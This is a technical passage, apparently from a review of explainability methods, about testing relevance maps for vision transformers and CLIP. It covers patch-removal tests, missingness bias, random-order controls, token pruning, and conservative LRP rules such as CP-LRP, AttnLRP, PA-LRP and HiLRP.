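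The following numbers are invented. Suppose we run the test on one pair twice, removing patches first in order of relevance and then in random order:

| Patches removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least relevant first | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.219 |
| Random order | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.205 |

With straight lines between the points, the first area is 0.25 × (0.300 + 0.295 + 0.280) = 0.219. A similarity that stayed at 0.30 throughout would give 0.225, so the map reaches 97% of the maximum, while the random order reaches 91%. Only the difference of 0.014 between the two areas is evidence for the map, because the rest of the area reflects how robust the model is to missing patches in general.

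The gap also looks small because the similarity may never come close to zero. We can find its lowest realistic value by running the encoder on [CLS] alone. If that gave 0.18, the similarity could fall by at most 0.12. After losing 75% of its patches, the photograph would keep three quarters of that 0.12 if the patches were removed in relevance order, and one third if they were removed in random order.

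In *Patch Ranking*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the curve for CLIP's classification accuracy can also rise as tokens are removed. To rank the tokens, they removed small square blocks of them from the input to CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder, one block at a time, and measured the effect of each removal. They used blocks because removing a single token changed the output too little to rank it. In one version, a token ranked low if the probability of the correct label stayed high without it. Removing the lowest-ranked 40% of tokens raised accuracy on a collection of flower photographs from 70.5% to 83.2%.

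That ranking relies on the correct labels, so it isn't a way to build a better classifier. But it shows that some patches count against the right answer. Removing them first increases the area under the curve, even though the output changes. A better test of whether the output stays the same is to measure its distance from the starting value, in either direction.

### Why the encoder must start again from its first layer

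Deleting tokens after the encoder has run would not test the maps, though it would take less computation because the encoder would run only once. CLIP's similarity depends only on the [CLS] vector after the last layer, and by then [CLS] has collected all the information it will use. Deleting all 196 patch tokens at that point would leave the similarity unchanged, so every map would get a perfect score.

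Deleting tokens halfway through the network reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the token for a piece of lawn attends to the dog's head in the third layer. If we delete the head's token after the sixth layer, the lawn's token still contains some information from the head, which can reach [CLS] in a later layer. The similarity stays high, and we might wrongly conclude that CLIP's result didn't depend on the head. The removal test on LXMERT had a similar weakness, because the object detector didn't run again on an altered photograph.

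The accuracy figures from Wu and colleagues have this limitation too. They computed their rankings by removing tokens before the encoder, but measured accuracy after deleting tokens at the fourth layer. That suits their aim of making CLIP faster, but by then the remaining tokens had already exchanged information with the deleted ones.

Instead of deleting tokens, we can mask them so that the other tokens can't attend to them. This is convenient because every image in a batch keeps the same number of tokens. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, explain that the two procedures give the same [CLS] output if the mask applies in every layer. If it applied in only some layers, content from a hidden patch could reach [CLS] through the unmasked ones.

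### Ways of removing a patch

The common ways of removing a patch differ in what they leave in the sequence:

| Way of removing | What stays in the sequence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Black, average or random colour | A token for a plain or noisy square | The model may treat the square as part of the scene |
| Blur | A token for the blurred content | Some of the content survives |
| Zeroed embedding | A token without image content | The token still takes up attention |
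| Attention masking after the softmax | No content from the patch | The remaining weights add up to less than one |
| Attention masking before the softmax, or token dropping | Nothing | The sequence is shorter than in training |

Masking attention before the softmax has a different effect from masking it afterward. Suppose [CLS] gives a weight of 0.2 to itself, 0.5 to patch 1 and 0.3 to patch 2. To remove patch 1 before the softmax, we set its score to minus infinity. The softmax distributes all the attention among the other tokens, with 0.4 for [CLS] and 0.6 for patch 2, as if patch 1 had never existed. If we instead set patch 1's weight to zero after the softmax, the other weights stay at 0.2 and 0.3. They sum to only 0.5, so the output of the attention step is smaller than usual. The output also still depends on patch 1, because its score helped determine the other two weights.

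*VISION DIFFMASK* (Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues, 2023) points out another problem with black squares: a vision transformer hasn't learned to ignore them and treats them as another source of information. The paper instead replaces removed patches with a vector trained for the purpose and used for every image. This is less arbitrary than black, but the model still receives an input in place of the patch.

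### Missingness bias

Missingness bias is a change in a model's output caused by the way we blank out a patch rather than by the loss of its content. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 26 million parameters, to ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million. They removed the same 16×16-pixel patches for both models, blacking them out for the ResNet and dropping their tokens for the transformer. They used three removal orders: random, most salient first and least salient first. A saliency map from a ResNet-50 determined the last two.

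When Jain and colleagues blacked out a random half of each photograph, the ResNet often predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", presumably because black squares on a grid resemble these things. Its predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least salient patches first. By the time a quarter of the photograph was black, its wrong predictions were largely unrelated to the original one. The transformer kept its original prediction for much longer, and when the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. In one example, it changed from "flatworm" to "sea slug".

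This comparison changes both the architecture and the way patches are removed. To separate the two, Jain and colleagues also ran the transformer on photographs with patches blacked out. It still had much less missingness bias than the ResNet, and dropping tokens reduced the bias further. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the transformer itself.

For the ResNet, filling the removed patches with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image or a random colour for each pixel gave results close to those for black. Blur caused less bias, but it removed too little information, as in the tests by Samek and colleagues. Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise the class of photographs that they had blurred completely.

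The bias can make a removal test useless for comparing maps. Jain and colleagues tested a ResNet and a transformer with dropped tokens, removing the most relevant patches according to four LIME maps: the model's own map, one from the same architecture with different random starting weights, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On the ResNet, predictions changed at about the same rate whichever map was used. On the transformer, they changed fastest with its own map, followed by the map from the same architecture with different starting weights. Removing patches according to the ResNet's map or the random one had little effect.

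Retraining the ResNet on photographs with half the patches blacked out made the four maps distinguishable, but retraining the transformer with half its tokens missing hardly changed its results. Jain and colleagues therefore concluded that researchers can test a vision transformer without retraining it, which would avoid ROAR's main problem, its reliance on a new network.

Vision transformers are not immune to the bias, however. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, studied a ViT-B/16 that classifies brain scans. Blacking out patches away from a tumour could change its prediction from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on altered and on intact images:

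$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \log \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of intact images that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the same share for the altered images. If the model labels half of the intact scans healthy but 90% of the altered ones, the bias is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The bias is zero if the shares stay the same, even if the model gets many individual altered scans wrong.

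Sridhar and colleagues corrected the bias without changing the model, by fitting a linear function of its output scores so that predictions on altered images would match those on intact ones. This was often as effective as retraining, and it worked better with a separate function for each fraction of missing patches. They argue that the bias is often a superficial distortion of the output. That may be true of a general drift towards "healthy", but no function of the output scores can restore information that the model lost in an earlier layer.

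CLIP's similarity is a single number, so a random-order control handles part of this problem. If missing patches lower the similarity by an amount that depends only on how many are missing, both curves fall equally and the gap between them stays the same. The control doesn't remove a bias that depends on the pattern of missing patches, for example when one order leaves a compact block and the other leaves scattered patches.

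### Masking with and without fine-tuning

Covert and colleagues were less confident that a vision transformer can handle missing patches without further training. They removed random patches from the inputs of ViT-Base classifiers for ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet), MURA (X-rays of bones and joints) and photographs of pets. They then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions for the partial and the complete image, which is zero if all class probabilities stay the same.

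They compared five ways of removing patches without fine-tuning: attention masking before the softmax, masking after it, black pixels, zeroed embeddings, and patches from other images. With less than 25% of the patches missing, most of these changed the predictions only slightly. Beyond that, the predictions moved further from the originals as more patches were removed.

Covert and colleagues then fine-tuned the classifiers on partial images. For each training image, they drew a number between 0 and 196, kept that many patches at random, and trained the model to reproduce the original classifier's prediction for the complete image. The fine-tuned models were the most accurate at every fraction of patches removed. Fine-tuning with attention masking and with black patches gave similar results, so once more than about a quarter of the image was removed, training on partial images mattered more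 than how the patches were removed.

This result and the finding that retraining hardly changes a vision transformer can both hold, because they rest on different measures. Jain and colleagues counted how often the top class changed, while Covert and colleagues compared all the class probabilities. A model whose probability for "dog" falls from 0.95 to 0.50 may still predict "dog", so the fall would show up only in the second measure. CLIP's similarity is also a continuous score, which makes the more cautious result the better guide to the test on CLIP. Values measured with 50% or 75% of the patches removed therefore deserve less trust than those measured with 10% or 20% removed.

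Fine-tuning has a cost of its own. If $f$ is the original classifier and $x_S$ the visible part of image $x$, the ideal fine-tuned model $g$ gives

$$g(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x) \mid x_S\right]$$

The fine-tuned model should output the original model's average prediction over all images that contain the visible patches. Suppose the original classifier recognises dogs only by their heads and ignores lawns, but most lawns in the dataset have a dog on them. When only the lawn is visible, the fine-tuned model should give "dog" a high probability, because the original would usually have predicted "dog" for the complete image. Removing the head then has little effect on the fine-tuned model's prediction, so a map that correctly highlights the head does badly in a most-relevant-first test. The fine-tuned model stays closer to the original than a model trained from scratch, as in ROAR, but it can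 still rely on patches that the original ignored.

Covert and colleagues also found that position embeddings can distort a test that involves retraining. Their mapping method did worse than several others when they retrained the classifier on images without the most relevant patches. They attributed this to the object-shaped holes that also affect ROAR. When they retrained without position embeddings, accuracy fell fastest with their method over the first few removals. An existing CLIP model has not learned to classify images by the shape of the gaps, so this result is no reason to discard position embeddings when testing one.

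### Patches that suffice and patches that the model needs

The least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first tests support different conclusions. If the similarity stays high while we remove the least relevant patches, the remaining patches are enough to produce it. If the similarity drops as soon as we remove the most relevant patches, it depended on something in them, unless the removal itself caused the drop.

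The two can differ. For example, suppose we compare a photograph of two dogs with the caption "a photo of a dog" and divide the photograph into ten equal blocks: one for the left dog, one for the right dog and eight for the lawn. The similarity is 0.30 as long as at least one dog is visible, and 0.20 otherwise. One map ranks the left dog highest, then the lawn, then the right dog. Another ranks both dogs above the lawn.

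| Map | Least relevant first: similarity falls at | Most relevant first: similarity falls at |
|---|---|---|
| Left dog only | 10th block | 10th block |
| Both dogs | 10th block | 2nd block |

The one-dog map gets a perfect result when we remove the least relevant blocks first. We remove the right dog immediately, but the left dog keeps the similarity at 0.30 until the end. This shows that the left dog is sufficient, but not that the right dog is irrelevant, since it would have been sufficient too.

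When we remove the most relevant blocks first, the same map gets the worst possible result, because we remove the dog on the right last. The model didn't need the dog on the left, although it may well have used that dog in the intact photograph. With the two-dog map, the fall when we remove the second block shows that the model needed at least one of the dogs, but not that it needed either one in particular.

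Leave-one-out, which removes each block by itself, would give both dogs zero relevance. Covert and colleagues instead estimate Shapley values, a method from game theory. A block's Shapley value is the weighted average change in the score when the block joins a set of others, taken over all possible sets. Whichever dog joins first raises the similarity by 0.10 and the second adds nothing, so each dog receives 0.05 and the lawn receives nothing. Computing exact values for 196 patches would require running the model on every subset, so Covert and colleagues trained a second transformer, ViT Shapley, to estimate them.

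The same ambiguity appears in an artificial task from Nalmpantis and colleagues. They trained a vision transformer to count the red squares in a 3×3 grid, and it reached 100% accuracy. The model can either count the red squares or subtract the number of other squares from nine, so we can't tell from the task alone which set a faithful map should highlight.

Their mapping method, VISION DIFFMASK, looks for sufficient patches directly. It learns to hide as many patches as possible while keeping the class probabilities close to the originals. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they compared it with three older methods by the area under the accuracy curve:

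| Method | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Most relevant first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| VISION DIFFMASK | 21.8 | 12.9 |
| Rollout | 17.8 | 18.8 |
| Chefer and colleagues (2020) | 17.1 | 9.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 14.7 | 12.6 |

VISION DIFFMASK leads clearly on sufficiency, which Nalmpantis and colleagues trained it for, but comes third when the most relevant patches are removed first. They attribute this to its sharp boundaries. It gives nearly all the patches of an aeroplane the same high score, so it can't rank the most important part of the aeroplane first. Averaging the two columns into a single ranking of methods would hide this difference.

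### Why the test needs a random order

Removing a large part of an image can have little effect on a vision transformer, whatever order the patches are removed in. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* by blacking out random patches in the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set and averaging five runs. With half of the patches black, DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters, still classified 70% of the photographs correctly, while a ResNet-50 classified 0.1% correctly. A larger model, DeiT-B, reached 37% with 90% of the patches black.

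The [CLS] vector was also fairly stable. Naseer and colleagues measured the correlation between the final vectors for the intact and altered photographs. With half of the patches black, the correlation was 0.77 for DeiT-B and 0.13 for the corresponding features of the ResNet. CLIP's image embedding comes from the same kind of vector, so its similarity to a caption may also change little when many patches are removed at random.

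The results of Covert and colleagues show that a high area under the curve means little without a random-order control. They measured the probability that the fine-tuned classifier assigned to the correct class on 1,000 ImageNette photographs. Their insertion test follows the one from RISE, but starts with no patches instead of a blurred image. With attention masking, this test produces the same partial images as removing the least relevant patches first, but in reverse order, so both tests give the same area under the curve.

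| Method | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Most relevant first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.969 | 0.917 |
| Chefer and colleagues (2020) | 0.967 | 0.779 |
| Raw attention | 0.962 | 0.793 |
| *Random order* | *0.951* | *0.951* |
| Rollout | 0.938 | 0.880 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.914 | 0.937 |

Random removal reaches 0.951 in the first test, so even a perfect map could improve on it by no more than 0.049. Rollout's score of 0.938 is high but worse than random removal's. In the second test, rollout does better than random, perhaps because it finds part of the object but ranks much of the rest badly. ViT Shapley has the best results in both tests, but it has an advantage because Covert and colleagues trained it on the same classifier's responses to partial images.

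On maps of the wrong classes, the 2020 method of Chefer and colleagues did worse than the random-order control. If such a map is good, removing its most relevant patches first should lower the wrong class's probability. The method gave an area of 0.022, compared with 0.005 for a random order. Its maps for different classes probably still highlight the main object, and removing that object makes the wrong classes more likely.

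A random order is an imperfect control, because it leaves patches scattered over the whole photograph, while most maps leave a connected region. We could instead rank the patches by the map of a different photograph, which would keep the shape of a typical map without using the content of the photograph being tested. Such a map would also benefit from photographers' habit of placing the subject near the centre. If the correct map did no better, its success would not show that it had captured anything specific to its photograph.

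### Evidence from token pruning

Token pruning in vision-language models gives another reason for caution. These models turn an image into hundreds or thousands of visual tokens, and pruning removes most of them to save computation. The goal, as in the least-relevant-first test, is to preserve the output with fewer tokens. But most pruning methods remove tokens after the vision encoder, so the remaining tokens may already hold information from the rest of the image.

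*Moving Beyond Diversity* (Lee, Wen and Choi, 2026) found that LLaVA-1.5 performed much better when it kept the visual tokens least similar to the question than when it kept the most similar ones. This held on all four benchmarks and at every number of tokens kept, with similarity measured as the cosine similarity between visual and text tokens in CLIP's shared space. In the paper's examples, background areas were often more similar to the question than the objects the question was about.

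This result shows that a plausible score can rank tokens badly, and that only a comparison with other orders reveals the problem. It doesn't show that relevancy maps rank patches backwards, because Lee and colleagues did not test gradient-weighted maps, and the similarity between one token and a text is a different quantity from the effect of a patch on the model's output.

The best tokens to keep also depend on the task. In *Bifocal*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept 144 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens, choosing either those most similar to the words of the question or those with the most attention from the vision encoder's [CLS] token. Similarity to the question worked better for locating a named object, and attention worked better for reading text. On general questions about images, even random selection preserved most of the model's performance, so passing the test on such questions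 is weak evidence that a map is faithful.

Yin and colleagues also kept only the patches on the correct object, which is close to what an ideal map would select. The task was to draw a box around the object that a phrase describes, and a box counted as correct if it overlapped enough with the true one.

| Visual tokens kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 576 | 64.5% |
| 144 on the correct object | 39.1% |
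| 80 on the target and 64 at random positions | 54.5% |
| 80 on the target and 64 identical averages of the image, spread over the grid | 56.6% |
| 80 on the target and 64 averages of separate areas | 63.0% |

The identical averages contain no information about any particular part of the image, yet accuracy was much higher with them than with the object's patches alone. The model apparently needs tokens spread over the whole grid to work out positions. In a least-relevant-first test on this task, accuracy would therefore fall even if the map correctly singled out the object. The effect may be smaller for CLIP, which doesn't have to give coordinates.

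The layer depth at which tokens are pruned also matters. *LearnPruner* (Takezoe, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that attention in vision encoders often concentrates on a few uninformative tokens, while text-to-image attention in the language model's middle layers is a good indicator of which tokens to keep. *When Text Matters* (2026) likewise reports that the text helps most at a suitable depth of the language model, though its method still uses the vision encoder's attention for a first round of pruning.

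In the deepest layers, the choice of which visual tokens to remove stops mattering. *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* (2025) tested several pruning methods on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. None did better than random removal from layer 21 onwards on MME, a general benchmark, or from layer 24 onwards on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images. By then the text tokens have probably taken in most of what they need from the image, so removing visual tokens can't show which parts of the image the answer depended on.

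## Propagation rules that preserve total relevance, 2022–2026

The maps of Chefer and colleagues rank patches, but the patch scores don't add up to the target score. In 2021 the team advised researchers to leave LRP out. But Lior Wolf, one of the team's three members, co-wrote a repaired LRP for transformers in 2022, and he and Hila Chefer worked on another version in 2025.

The repairs start from gradient × input, which matches the ε rule in a ReLU network. If that network has no biases, these products add up to its output, but in a transformer, normalisation and attention prevent this.

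### Why relevance vanishes at normalisation layers

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a set of values and divides by their standard deviation. If we double all the values, the mean and the standard deviation double too, so the output stays the same. For any function $f$ with this property and any positive number $c$,

$$f(cx) = f(x)$$

$$\left.\frac{d}{dc} f(cx)\right|_{c=1} = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = 0$$

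The sum in the second line is the total of gradient × input. The relevance below the normalisation adds up to zero, however large the output is.

Suppose a layer divides the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, so the first output is 0.6. The gradient of that output is 0.128 with respect to the first input and −0.096 with respect to the second. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero.

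Real normalisation layers add a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation isn't quite complete. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived how much relevance is left:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_i R(y_i)$$

With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, only about one millionth of the relevance passes back through a normalisation layer. In a vision transformer, skip connections carry some relevance around most of these layers, so the patches still receive scores. But no skip connection bypasses the last normalisation layer, just before the classifier. Below that layer, the total relevance no longer has a fixed relation to the logit.

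### Attention multiplies two computed factors

Gradient × input also doubles the relevance when attention multiplies weights by values, because it assigns the full product to each factor. Chefer and colleagues had already corrected the same doubling in LRP by rescaling.

The softmax adds a further error. Ali and colleagues worked out the total for a whole attention head. Let $x_i$ be the tokens that supply the content, $x'_j$ the tokens that supply the queries, and $y_j$ the outputs. If the attention scores $q$ and the content both average zero under the attention weights, then

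$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

The covariance in the last term is non-zero if tokens with high scores tend to differ in content from tokens with low scores. This is usually so, because the head computes the scores from the content. As a result, some heads count for too much in the map and others for too little.

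### CP-LRP: fixed attention weights and denominators

Ali and colleagues solved both problems by treating the attention weights and the normalisation's denominator as constants. Attention is then a weighted sum with fixed weights $p_{ij}$, and normalisation only subtracts the mean and multiplies by a fixed number. Both operations are linear, so the basic LRP rule applies to them:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\, p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\, p_{i'j}}\, R(y_j) \qquad \text{(attention)}$$

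$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij} - \frac{1}{N})}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,(\delta_{i'j} - \frac{1}{N})}\, R(y_j) \qquad \text{(normalisation)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of values in the mean, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. In the example with (3, 4), if the denominator is fixed at 5, the first output has gradients of 0.2 and 0 with respect to the two inputs. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 0.6 and 0, which add up to the output.

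The method, which later papers call CP-LRP for "conservative propagation", needs no special backward pass. The programmer marks the two quantities as constants and computes gradient × input as usual, in the same amount of time. But queries and keys receive no relevance, so CP-LRP gives no credit to a patch that mattered only because it directed attention to another patch.

Ali and colleagues checked conservation on a film-review classifier and a handwritten-digit classifier. With CP-LRP, the relevance scores added up to nearly the model's output, and they attributed the small deviations to biases. With plain gradient × input, the totals for the digit classifier were almost anticorrelated with its output.

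They also ran two removal tests. The first starts with an empty input, adds the most relevant parts first, and is scored by the area under the curve for the correct class's probability. The second removes the parts with the smallest absolute relevance first and measures the squared change in the model's output, so it penalises a rise as well as a fall. The digit model is a graph transformer whose tokens are small, irregular image regions, not square patches.

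| Method | Reviews: adding (higher is better) | Reviews: removing (lower is better) | Digits: adding | Digits: removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 3.97 | 0.324 | 69.82 |
| Rollout | 0.713 | 2.43 | 0.358 | 115.2 |
| Chefer and colleagues (2021) | 0.821 | 2.26 | 0.426 | 59.81 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 2.10 | 0.942 | 18.06 |
| Only attention weights fixed | 0.855 | 2.02 | 0.942 | 18.03 |
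| Only denominators fixed | 0.907 | 1.78 | 0.947 | 17.55 |
| Both fixed (CP-LRP) | 0.908 | 1.56 | 0.948 | 17.49 |

The normalisation rule produces most of the improvement on the reviews. Neither rule makes much difference on the digits, even though the totals of gradient × input were badly wrong there. A map can therefore violate conservation severely and still rank the parts of an image almost as well as one that satisfies it.

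### AttnLRP: relevance for queries and keys

In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) objected that CP-LRP leaves out how the attention weights are computed. They argued that this makes maps less faithful and makes it impossible to explain the query and key layers. Their method propagates relevance through every step of attention.

For the product of attention weights $A$ and values $V$, with output $O$, the weight that token $j$ gives to token $i$ receives

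$$R_{A_{ji}} = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\, R_{O_{jp}}$$

The relevance of each value is the sum of the same terms over $j$ instead of $p$. The 2 in the denominator splits each contribution equally between weight and value. This agrees with the Shapley value, since whichever factor is added second contributes the whole product.

For the softmax, which turns scores $z$ into weights $s$, the rule is

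$$R_{z_i} = z_i \Big(R_{s_i} - s_i \sum_j R_{s_j}\Big)$$

The product rule then divides each score's relevance between query and key. For normalisation, Achtibat and colleagues hold the denominator constant, as in CP-LRP, and show that a Taylor expansion around zero gives the same rule. An activation function such as GELU has one input and one output, so the input receives all the relevance. Early LRP implementations for transformers omitted this last step and used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025).

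A small example shows how the two methods differ. Suppose [CLS] attends to two patches with scores of 1.39 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The patches have values of 1 and 2, so the output is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, and we set its relevance to 1.2.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | [CLS] query | Absorbed by the softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 0.345 | 0.200 | −0.055 | 0.711 |
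| Leave-one-out | −0.8 | 0.2 | | |

AttnLRP first assigns relevance of 0.4 and 0.2 to the two values, and the same amounts to the two attention weights. The softmax rule then converts the weights' relevance into −0.111 for the first score and 0 for the second. The negative relevance makes sense because more attention to patch 1 means less to patch 2, which has the larger value. Patch 1 still has the higher relevance under both methods, although removing it would raise the output to 2.

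The softmax absorbs 0.711 because Achtibat and colleagues treat it as having a hidden bias. Even if all scores are zero, the softmax gives each of $N$ tokens a weight of $1/N$. No input causes those weights, so they assign the bias a share of the relevance and regard that share as preserved.

They also wanted to avoid the numerical instability of earlier versions of LRP. Those versions assigned all the relevance to the scores, sometimes giving relevance to a score of zero, and the next rule then divided by a number close to zero. On a question about an article on Mount Everest, relevance reached magnitudes of 10¹⁵ under those versions but stayed between −4 and 4 under AttnLRP and CP-LRP.

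In their removal tests, Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens with a baseline value and measured the area between the curves for removing the least relevant tokens first and the most relevant tokens first, where a larger area is better.

| Method | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
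| Chefer and colleagues (2021) | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | – | – |
| CP-LRP with the ε rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP with the γ rule | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

KernelSHAP uses 2,000 samples per map to estimate Shapley values for about 100 image segments. AttnLRP did better with a single backward pass.

AttnLRP ranks first in every column, but on images almost all of its lead over the original CP-LRP comes from the γ rule in the linear layers. Adding that rule raised CP-LRP from 2.53 to 6.06, and the new attention rules added only 0.13. In the Llama 2 language model, where both methods used the ε rule, the attention rules made a much larger difference.

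Achtibat and colleagues use the γ rule in vision transformers because gradients there are very noisy, but they acknowledge that the value of γ still needs careful adjustment. A larger γ brings the rule closer to the z+ rule, whose maps hardly differ between classes.

The method also assigns relevance to neurons inside the model, and the team tested some of these scores by changing the neurons. In the language model Phi-1.5, one neuron received high relevance for the prediction "Arctic" after "The ice bear lives in the". When the team switched it off and amplified a neuron related to sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. This shows that these neurons can influence the output, though the amplification may account for most of the change.

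### Relevance for position

A vision transformer adds a position embedding to each patch embedding, so part of the relevance at the first layer belongs to the position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that existing methods have no rule for this part. Their method, PA-LRP, divides the relevance of the sum $z_i = E_i + P_i$ between the patch embedding $E_i$ and the position embedding $P_i$:

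$$R(P_i) = P_i\, \frac{R(z_i)}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}$$

If an entry of the patch embedding is 0.6 and the matching entry of the position embedding is 0.4, the position embedding receives 40% of the relevance. A map that includes only the patch embedding's relevance loses that share. Ali and colleagues measured relevance at the sum of the two vectors in their conservation check, so they avoided this loss.

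Many newer models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys in every layer by angles that depend on the token's position. CP-LRP assigns no relevance to queries or keys, so it can't assign any to these rotations. PA-LRP builds on AttnLRP and gives the rotation half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. It records positional relevance separately for each layer.

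Bakish and colleagues report that PA-LRP outperformed AttnLRP in removal tests on the vision transformer DeiT and on language models such as LLaMA 3. In some cases, positional relevance alone outperformed established methods. On photographs, this may be partly because subjects often sit near the centre.

Including positional relevance in the map suits removal tests that drop tokens better than tests that cover patches with black squares. Dropping a token deletes its position embedding along with the patch, but the model still receives the position of a covered patch. The final PA-LRP map does not conserve total relevance. It sums only the positive parts of the semantic and positional relevance, so the total can exceed the target score.

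### HiLRP: four types of operation

All these rules assume a transformer with the same grid of tokens in every layer. Newer vision models often merge neighbouring patches, restrict attention to windows or replace the softmax. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) argues that such models differ mainly in how they arrange four types of operation, and that each type needs only one rule.

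| Operation | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Projections, pooling, convolutions | ε or γ rule |
| Product of two computed factors | Query times key, weights times values | Fix one factor, or split equally |
| Normalisation or gating | Softmax, layer normalisation | Fix the denominator or gate |
| Reindexing | Splitting into heads, shifting windows | Copy the relevance to the original position |

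If each operation preserves total relevance, so does any sequence of them. In patch merging, for example, the windowed transformer Swin joins the vectors of a 2×2 group of patches end to end and multiplies the result by a learned matrix. Joining only reindexes the entries and the multiplication is linear, so patch merging needs no new rule. Nishankar and colleagues use the γ rule with γ = 0.25 for the matrix and follow CP-LRP for the attention step.

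*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) uses a similar method. It propagates relevance through the graph of elementary operations that a deep-learning library records to compute gradients, and it processes each operation after all the relevance from later operations has arrived.

When Nishankar and colleagues applied AttnLRP to five such models without rules for the added operations, the total went badly wrong. A value of 1 in this table means that the relevance at the input adds up to the logit:

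| Model | AttnLRP without added rules | HiLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

The totals are zero because relevance cancels at normalisation layers. A single normalisation without a propagation rule is enough to cause this, and the software raises no error, so HiLRP checks for such normalisations and stops the calculation if it finds one. The zero-sum maps didn't look broken, since their brightest pixel lay on the object in 80% to 93% of the photographs, depending on the model.

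HiLRP's relevance totals are far from 1. Its token-level rules preserved relevance almost to the limit of numerical precision in a reference implementation, and Nishankar and colleagues attribute the losses to the γ rule in the patch embedding and convolutional layers. They state that conservation holds for every value of γ, but also that the total for EfficientViT-B2 depends on γ. They found no satisfactory rule for MobileViT-v2, which normalises over the whole image at once.

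### A conserved map for CLIP

CLIP has one more normalisation, at the very end, where it scales the image embedding $z$ to a vector $u$ of length one before comparing it with the text embedding $w$. For the similarity $s$, the total of gradient × input at the embedding is

$$z \cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial z} = z \cdot \frac{w - s\,u}{\lVert z \rVert} = u \cdot w - s = 0$$

The relevance map for every caption therefore starts from a total of zero. HiLRP treats the length $\lVert z \rVert$ as a constant, which makes the total $s$. Because the caption stays fixed, all the relevance goes to the image, and the ordinary rules apply from there.

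Nishankar and colleagues tried this on CLIP's ViT-B/16 with photographs of a koala, a panda and an owl. The koala photograph had a similarity of 0.33 to its own caption and 0.20 to "a photo of a car", and the gaps for the other two animals were similar. More of the positive relevance also fell on the animal when the caption matched. The team presents these maps only as illustrations, notes that CLIP's evidence is spread widely over the image, and doesn't report a removal test for the maps.

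Conservation causes a difficulty here because unrelated images and texts still have some similarity in CLIP. The koala photograph has a similarity of 0.20 with the car caption, so a map for that caption has to divide 0.20 among the patches of a photograph without a car. The map for the koala caption presumably includes much of the same baseline similarity.

A map of the difference between the two captions' scores would add up to 0.13 and might show more clearly which parts of the photograph favour the koala caption. It is easy to calculate because, with fixed weights and denominators, it is one caption's map minus the other's. Ali and colleagues propagated a difference of this kind, the positive output minus the negative one, when they looked for gender bias in a model that classifies film reviews.

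### How much relevance the softmax rule keeps

HiLRP uses CP-LRP for attention because of an ablation by Nishankar and colleagues that compared CP-LRP with AttnLRP's softmax rule. CP-LRP retained 0.82 of the relevance, while AttnLRP's rule retained only 0.29. On ViT-B, AttnLRP's rule located the object better but more than doubled the conservation error. They concluded that AttnLRP's rule increases a map's contrast but doesn't decompose the logit.

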